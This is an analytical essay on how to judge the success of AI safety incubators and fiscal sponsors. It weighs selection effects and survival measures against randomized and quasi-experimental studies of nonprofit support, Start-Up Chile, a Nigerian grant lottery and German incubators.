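BlueDot Impact reports that 50 people have taken part in its Incubator Week and that past cohorts have raised over $10 million in external funding. If the participants formed 25 pairs, each pair would have raised about $400,000 on average, close to what the typical Catalyze organization wanted.

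But BlueDot doesn't break down the total, so a few companies could account for most of it. If one company had raised $8 million, the other 24 pairs would have averaged about $83,000. If half of those 24 had raised nothing, the typical pair would have very little. The median and the number of pairs that raised nothing would be far more useful to a founder.

Seven people took part in the first cohort, and BlueDot named one start-up that it backed, Exona, which prices the risks of using AI models. Exona received £50,000, raised more money afterwards and soon began hiring. A total that included Exona would reflect a real success but leave out the participants who didn't start anything.

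A single company like Goodfire, one of Halcyon Futures' best-known projects, can greatly distort an average. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of the Catalyze page, Goodfire raised $150 million in one round at a $1.25 billion valuation. If the other six organizations on Ryan Kidd's list of Halcyon's projects had each raised $1 million, the average for all seven would be about $22 million and the median $1 million. Transluce is another well-known Halcyon project, but we can't judge how the rest fared from these two.

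More than one program can also count the same organization as a success. Catalyze and 5050 could both claim Coordinal. TamperSec went through Catalyze and the def/acc program, and also had backing from Impact Academy. Adding up the programs' published totals would therefore overstate the number of new organizations.

Counting organizations is a poor way to measure the Generator Residency, because most of its 27 residents were not trying to start one. Kairos and Constellation describe residents who worked as chiefs of staff, organized events or recruited for METR in the summer of 2026. Others started projects that could continue. Two planned an eight-day course in Washington to introduce 15 technical specialists to AI policy, and another invited 40 leading debaters to a weekend on AI safety.

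One resident built Talent Commons, a shared database of people who have applied to AI safety programs and jobs. Kairos is now testing it with several other organizations and has set up a team to run it. The project would not appear in a count of new organizations, although it has an owner, money and users. It is too early to judge most of the other projects, since the first cohort ended only in August.

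### Would they have succeeded anyway?

None of these records can show how much a program helped, partly because of the selection effect. Suppose that 200 teams apply to an incubator, and 20 of them would build a lasting organization without any help. The incubator admits 11 teams and is good at spotting talent, so seven of the 11 come from those 20. Even if the incubator adds nothing, 64% of the teams it admitted will survive, compared with 7% of those it rejected (13 of 189).

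Real programs select at least as deliberately as this. Catalyze took 11 organizations from over 200 applicants, and TamperSec's founder had been working on the idea full-time since September 2024, before the pilot began. BlueDot invited what it called the "strongest, most entrepreneurial participants" from its course to its second Incubator Week. Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, had already founded a recruiting company that raised $80 million, so he would have had a good chance of raising money whoever helped him.

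Fiscal sponsors select differently, favoring projects that already have money or expect to get it. Projects that can't find their next grant also tend to drop off the sponsor's list, so a few years later it mostly shows projects that could raise money.

Growth in funding also makes it harder to tell whether a program works. If funders back one in five new organizations in one year and two in five a couple of years later, a program that starts in between will appear to have doubled its participants' success rate even if it is useless. Funding has grown over this period. The Alignment Project, run by the British government's AI Security Institute, started in July 2025 with over £15 million and has since grown to £27 million. Recent graduates therefore had more places to apply than those who finished two years earlier.

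Changes outside an incubator's control can also make a good program look bad. Claude Code and similar products overtook Coordinal and Luthien, and probably would have done so without Catalyze's involvement. An incubator with the same staff and mentors might have had a better record if all its teams had worked on policy that year.

Founders' accounts at least show how a program might have helped. Dhyani had no idea how to build a company or a nonprofit before the pilot, and knew enough to begin by the end of it. Mehta could not imagine Coordinal existing without Catalyze. But the funder who eventually invested had heard both founders' pitches at the program and declined. That decision changed only after the contact at the co-working space and a careful email, so it is hard to say how much of the $125,000 Catalyze should get credit for.

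## What do studies outside AI safety show about survival?

A lottery can separate a program's effect from its ability to choose applicants who would have done well anyway. If comparable applicants enter a draw and only some get help, a large difference between the two groups later probably comes from the help. Researchers have run such lotteries with American nonprofits and Nigerian businesses. Other researchers have compared applicants who barely got into a program with those who barely missed.

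### Advice and small grants for 454 nonprofits

The US government created the Compassion Capital Fund in 2002 to strengthen religious and community groups that serve poor areas. The Administration for Children and Families' *Research Brief—Building Non-Profit Capacity* (2010) explains that the fund was created because funders often pay only for direct services, which leaves little for a group's own needs. The fund paid larger organizations to train smaller ones, advise them and give them small grants.

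*Improving Capacity among Nonprofits* (Minzner, Jastrzab and colleagues, 2010) tested the program on 454 nonprofits that applied to ten of these larger organizations in 2007. Each of the ten set its own entry rules. Five gave grants only to groups with yearly budgets under $500,000, and a sixth set the limit at $300,000. The researchers randomly chose 237 eligible groups to get help. The other 217 had to wait 15 months for grants or individual advice, though they could attend open workshops and look for help elsewhere.

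Most of these groups were small, and their average age was 16 years, although a third were under five. A quarter took in less than $25,000 a year, and 40% had an unpaid director. About 15% had a fiscal sponsor, but Minzner and colleagues don't report separate results for them, so the trial can't show whether sponsorship helps.

The groups chosen for help received an average of 43 hours of individual advice, compared with 15 hours for the control group. About 78% also received a grant, averaging $10,712, or roughly a tenth of a typical budget. They spent the money on things like computers, accounting software and consultants.

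After 15 months, the researchers surveyed both groups again. The last column below adjusts for differences between the groups at the start.

| Outcome | Helped group, before and after | Control group, before and after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed its own strengths and needs in the past year | 44%, 86% | 41%, 59% | +27 points |
| Had a written strategic plan | 43%, 64% | 45%, 53% | +11 points |
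| Kept financial records in software | 74%, 85% | 77%, 77% | +9 points |
| Had someone responsible for finances | 95%, 98% | 96%, 93% | +6 points |
| Got money from a new source in the past year | 38%, 52% | 39%, 35% | +17 points |
| Won federal money for the first time | 0%, 19% | 0%, 8% | +12 points |

Some of these estimates have wide margins of error. The effect on strategic plans, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 19 points. But the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, because 30 of 120 specific outcomes differed significantly between the groups, and chance alone would produce about six.

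One of the 30 was negative. The helped groups' average income from state and local government fell from about $50,000 to under $10,000, while the control group's hardly changed. The estimated loss, about $25,000, is more than twice the average grant from the program. A few large grants ending at a bad time could explain it. But the researchers also found no significant difference in how many grant applications succeeded. The helped groups looked for money in more places, but it isn't clear that they raised more.

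The groups reported these results themselves, and 87% of the helped groups completed the full survey, compared with 63% of the control group. Minzner and colleagues adjusted for this difference, but they couldn't determine by adjusting why so many control groups didn't answer. The table understates the program's benefit if those groups were in chaos, and overstates it if they were busy and doing well.

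The trial provides almost no evidence about survival. Eight helped groups (3%) and nine control groups (4%) had closed by the follow-up, and the researchers left them out of the comparison. They also couldn't establish whether another 11 helped groups and 29 control groups still existed. If all of those had closed, the closure rates would be 8% and 18%, a large difference in the program's favor, but the rates would stay nearly equal if none had.

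Groups less than six years old gained about as much as older ones. Groups spending under $100,000 a year improved more than larger ones at basic financial tasks, such as putting someone in charge of the accounts. Both findings are encouraging for small, new organizations whose founders do their own bookkeeping.

Researchers at North Carolina State University and American University studied proposals that more than 400 nonprofits had sent to one foundation over 12 years, and tracked each applicant's finances for three years after the decision. According to North Carolina State's *For Nonprofits, Even Non-Finance ‘Capacity Grants’ Stimulate Financial Growth*, grants to strengthen an organization led to long-term financial growth, whatever they paid for. Grants for financial skills did no better than the rest. The foundation chose whom to fund, though, so some of the growth may be a selection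 effect.

### Start-Up Chile: desks, cash and coaching

Start-Up Chile is a government program that brings young companies to Santiago for six months. It gives each one about $40,000 and a desk in a shared office, and takes no equity. About a fifth of participants also win a place in what Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee call the entrepreneurship school (*The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, 2017). They meet staff, other founders and an industry expert for half an hour a month, set goals, and must account for their progress. They also represent the program at public events, and Start-Up Chile advertises their names.

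The program ranked applicants by judges' scores and took about 100 per round. The company ranked 100th is probably about as good as the one ranked 101st, so comparing companies just above and just below the cutoff comes close to comparing the winners and losers of a lottery. This method is called a regression discontinuity design. The researchers studied 3,258 applicants, of whom 616 took part. For the school, they compared companies on either side of an informal cutoff among 276 that had competed for a place.

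| Comparison | Difference in survival | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All participants and all rejected applicants, adjusted for background | +25 points | +20 to +30 |
| Cash and a desk, near the cutoff | −4 points | −49 to +42 |
| School added to cash and a desk, near the cutoff | +9 points | −27 to +45 |

These figures count a company as surviving if it still showed signs of activity online. The simple comparison in the top row, the kind an incubator might publish on its website, makes the program look excellent. The advantage disappears among companies near the cutoff, as we would expect if Start-Up Chile mostly picked companies that would have survived anyway.

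This isn't proof, however, because the interval for cash and a desk is very wide. Only companies near the cutoff are informative, and ranking just above it raised a company's chance of taking part by only about 30 percentage points, since some companies above it didn't take part and some below it did. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee argue that most of their estimates had enough data to detect an effect, but the survival estimate is compatible with either a large benefit or serious harm.

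The school had clearer effects on growth. Over almost five years, it raised a company's chance of finding further investment by 21 percentage points, with an interval from −2 to +44. Average investment rose from about $37,000 to $112,000, and average staff from 0.9 to 1.8. In the simplest analysis, all three results narrowly miss the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, though some other versions meet it. Leatherbee was on the program's advisory board at the time.

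Investment tripled with only half an hour of coaching a month. Being publicly named one of the program's best companies may have done more to attract investors than the advice did. The researchers consider both explanations and can't separate them. Founders choosing an incubator should probably consider the quality of its advice and ask which funders take its opinion seriously.

### Nigeria: $50,000 by lottery

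*Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (McKenzie, 2017) studied a much larger lottery. In 2011 the Nigerian government invited people aged 40 or under to submit plans for starting or expanding a business. It received almost 24,000 applications and offered the best 6,000 a four-day course in writing a business plan. The highest-scoring plans won automatically. A lottery chose 729 winners from 1,841 other good plans and left the remaining 1,112 as a control group. The lottery winners received about $50,000 each.

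Everyone in the lottery had taken the course, so the comparison measures the effect of winning the money. The government paid it in four installments, and the last two were conditional on modest sales and hiring. Nearly all the winners met the conditions.

| Years after applying | New businesses: control group operating | Effect of winning (95% interval) | Existing businesses: control group operating | Effect of winning (95% interval) |
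|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | +22 points (16 to 27) | 87% | +8 points (3 to 14) |
| 2 | 57% | +36 points (31 to 40) | 84% | +13 points (8 to 18) |
| 3 | 54% | +37 points (33 to 42) | 76% | +20 points (13 to 26) |
| 5 | 53% | +24 points (19 to 30) | 76% | +10 points (2 to 17) |

The effects are large, and the intervals are much narrower than in Chile. For people without a business, the figures reflect both starting one and keeping it going. More than half of the control group did both without a grant.

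The winners' new businesses were also larger. After three years, 34% had at least ten workers, compared with 11% in the control group. This advantage had about halved by the fifth year, during Nigeria's worst recession in three decades, but it persisted more than three years after the last payment. The effect on profits was less certain by then.

McKenzie looked for other explanations but found little evidence for them. Winners had no more mentors or business contacts than the control group, and were no more confident in their abilities. They bought more equipment and stock and hired more people. He also had interviewers count the workers they could see on the premises, and found a similar gap between winners and the control group.

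After five years, it took about four grants, or $200,000, for one additional new business to be operating. For existing businesses, it took about ten grants, or roughly $500,000. These figures leave out growth among businesses that would have survived anyway, but a funder with a control group could use the same calculation to compare AI safety programs.

Grants of $50,000 helped businesses in Nigeria a lot, while $40,000 and a desk had no detectable effect in Chile. The two studies may still agree, because the Nigerian effect on existing businesses after three years, 20 percentage points, is well within the Chilean confidence interval. If the effects do differ, one reason may be that the Nigerian businesses had very little access to credit. The largest grant equaled more than six years' sales for the typical existing business in the lottery. Another may be that many of the companies in Chile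 made software or websites and needed less equipment.

### Do incubated firms outlive similar firms?

German cities and regions have supported business incubators for decades, mostly by offering young firms space and shared services. *A Control Group Study of Incubators’ Impact to Promote Firm Survival* (Schwartz, 2010) compared 371 firms that had left five of these incubators with 371 similar firms that had never been in one. The study covered ten years, much longer than the trials in Nigeria and America. Schwartz concluded that being in an incubator did not improve a firm's chance of long-term survival.

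Matching firms on traits such as age and industry gives weaker evidence than a lottery because it can't account for unrecorded differences. If the incubators admitted founders who struggled to find space elsewhere, the comparison would understate the benefit. It could also miss a small effect. If about half of each group survived, a difference of up to 7 percentage points could easily be chance. But an effect as large as the one in Nigeria would probably have shown up.

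Firms may be especially vulnerable just after they leave an incubator. Schwartz (2009), in *Beyond Incubation*, studied 352 firms from five German incubators and found that their survival prospects worsened immediately after they left, for up to three years. Cheap rent and services may have been keeping weak firms open, or good firms may never have learned to manage without them. A program that measures survival only at graduation would miss these closures.

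In a sample of 149 German firms, *Incubation Time, Incubator Age, and Firm Survival after Graduation* links more time in an incubator to worse survival after leaving. Struggling firms may have stayed longer, so this isn't a good reason to push founders out early. But it suggests that an extra year of subsidized space is a poor substitute for whatever a firm is missing.

The results also depend on what an incubator offers and where it is. What Works Growth's *Incubators Toolkit*, a review of evaluations for local governments, cites a study which found that in areas with a lot of competition, training and networking events helped firms survive, but incubators that admitted only certain industries reduced survival. Another study in the review found that firms in areas with dense networks of entrepreneurs were less likely to survive, with no difference in sales or staff. Incubators for AI safety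 are specialized and mostly in Berkeley, San Francisco and London, so neither finding is reassuring. But research groups may gain more from their neighbors than firms do, since neighboring firms compete for customers.

Accelerators take groups of companies through short programs, so they might work differently from an office that firms occupy for years. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee cite Hallen, Bingham and Cohen as arguing that companies in an accelerator learn from the experience of others connected to it. If so, the choice of participants and alumni matters as much as the curriculum. A nonprofit founder could learn from another team's failed grant application and avoid the same mistake.

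### When closing early is a good result

Some projects ought to close, so survival is an imperfect measure of success. Yu studied accelerators for technology companies and argued that they speed up both success and failure, because founders find out sooner how good their idea is. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee offer this as one possible reason why cash and office space had no visible effect in Chile. If the program helped good companies grow and led weak ones to close, the average effect on survival could be zero.

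Suppose ten teams start AI safety organizations, and four have ideas that deserve years of funding. Without an incubator, eight teams are still running after a year, including those four. With an incubator, five are still running, again including those four. The incubator lowers the survival rate from 80% to 50% but raises the share of surviving teams that deserve their funding from 50% to 80%.

Early closure also saves money. If two founders who together spend $16,000 a month stop after four months instead of nine, they save $80,000, about enough for another average-sized Seed Grant from BlueDot. They can also take jobs or start something better five months sooner.

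All of this depends on the right teams closing. If the incubator had closed three of the eight at random, it would probably have lost one or two of the good ones, and the survival rate would have been the same 50%. Teams can also close because they ran out of money while a funder was still reading their application, which isn't evidence for or against their ideas. An incubator that wants credit for early closures should record why each team stopped, what it had learned by then, and whether someone outside the program agreed with the decision. That person may be wrong too, but a nonprofit has no customers and so has little other evidence to judge by.

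### Charity Entrepreneurship

Charity Entrepreneurship, now called Ambitious Impact, is the closest nonprofit model for an AI safety incubator. It has launched dozens of charities since 2018, mostly in global health and animal welfare. Its staff research promising ideas, then recruit founders, train them, help them find a co-founder and introduce them to donors.

Around 2023, the organization estimated that 40% of its charities were at least as cost-effective as the best in their fields. Another 40% were doing some good but had not reached that level, or it was too early to tell. The remaining 20% had closed or might close.

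That would be an extraordinary record if accurate, but Charity Entrepreneurship was judging its own charities. The last category also includes both charities that had closed and ones that were still operating, so 20% is not a closure rate. New charities went into the middle category for their first year, which made the results look steadier than they were. There was also no control group of applicants rejected by lottery, so we can't tell how many founders would have started good charities without the program.

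Some outside evaluators have backed its charities. GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities in global health, has funded Fortify Health. Fortify Health helps Indian mills add iron and vitamins to flour. An evaluator can estimate what it costs to prevent a case of anemia and compare that with other programs, but nobody has a comparable measure for AI safety.

AI safety incubators would also find it harder to copy how Charity Entrepreneurship chooses ideas. It can look for health programs that have worked in one country and find founders to run them in another. An AI safety incubator will often ask founders to try something nobody has done before, so it should probably expect more failures, even if its founders and training are just as good.

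### What should transfer to AI safety?

The American trial is the best evidence that practical help makes small nonprofits better organized. Payroll and bookkeeping are much the same in a homeless shelter and an AI research group, so this finding should transfer well. A founder who hires an operations agency can reasonably expect better accounts. It is still unclear whether the organization would then last longer, since the trial couldn't establish this even for the shelters.

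The finding about new sources of money is less likely to hold for AI safety organizations. A youth charity can apply to local foundations, churches, businesses and several levels of government, and a workshop on grant writing may help with all of them. An AI safety organization may have only five or six realistic funders. Once it has applied to them all, better fundraising skills can improve its applications but can't give it many more funders to approach.

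The Nigerian results apply only partly to AI safety organizations. More money will keep a nonprofit that lives on grants open for longer. But the Nigerian winners were still ahead more than three years after the grants ended because they had bought equipment, hired people and found customers. An AI safety nonprofit that spends $50,000 on salaries may have a good paper or a useful tool afterwards, but it has no income from customers and still needs another grant. The effect of a single grant on survival will probably fade much faster in AI safety, except for companies with something to sell.

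The Nigerian lottery excluded the highest-scoring plans because those had already won, so its large effects came from applicants who were good but not outstanding on paper. Funders who turn away such applicants may be losing organizations that would have done well, although AI safety funders choose among very different people and projects.

Coaching and public endorsement could matter even more in AI safety than in Chile, because there are so few funders that one respected incubator's opinion might reach all of them. But a program can help its own teams at the expense of others. If a funder has money for ten grants and an incubator's graduates win two more of them, two other teams lose out. Comparing graduates with rejected applicants would count this effect twice, once as the graduates' gain and again as the comparison group's loss. McKenzie checked for a similar problem in Nigeria and found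 no sign of it, but those businesses were spread across a country of 170 million people. The problem is smaller in AI safety if lukeprog is right that large funders have more money than good projects to spend it on.

The German findings suggest that the period after a program ends is risky. A project that leaves its fiscal sponsor and a subsidized office in the same month has to replace its payroll, insurance and desks while also looking for money. Spreading these changes over several months would be safer. Sponsors and incubators could also easily keep in touch with their projects for a few years afterwards, which would give them much better survival data than they publish now.

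AI safety programs could run their own lotteries, but a trial would need about 90 organizations that get help and 90 that don't to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in survival from 50% to 70%. Catalyze's pilot had 11 organizations, so several incubators would have to pool their results for years or measure something that changes faster, such as how many hours founders spend on administration. Fiscal sponsors could start sooner. Rethink Priorities hears from far more projects than it can take, so when it has one place and three equally good applicants, it could draw lots and track how all three do.
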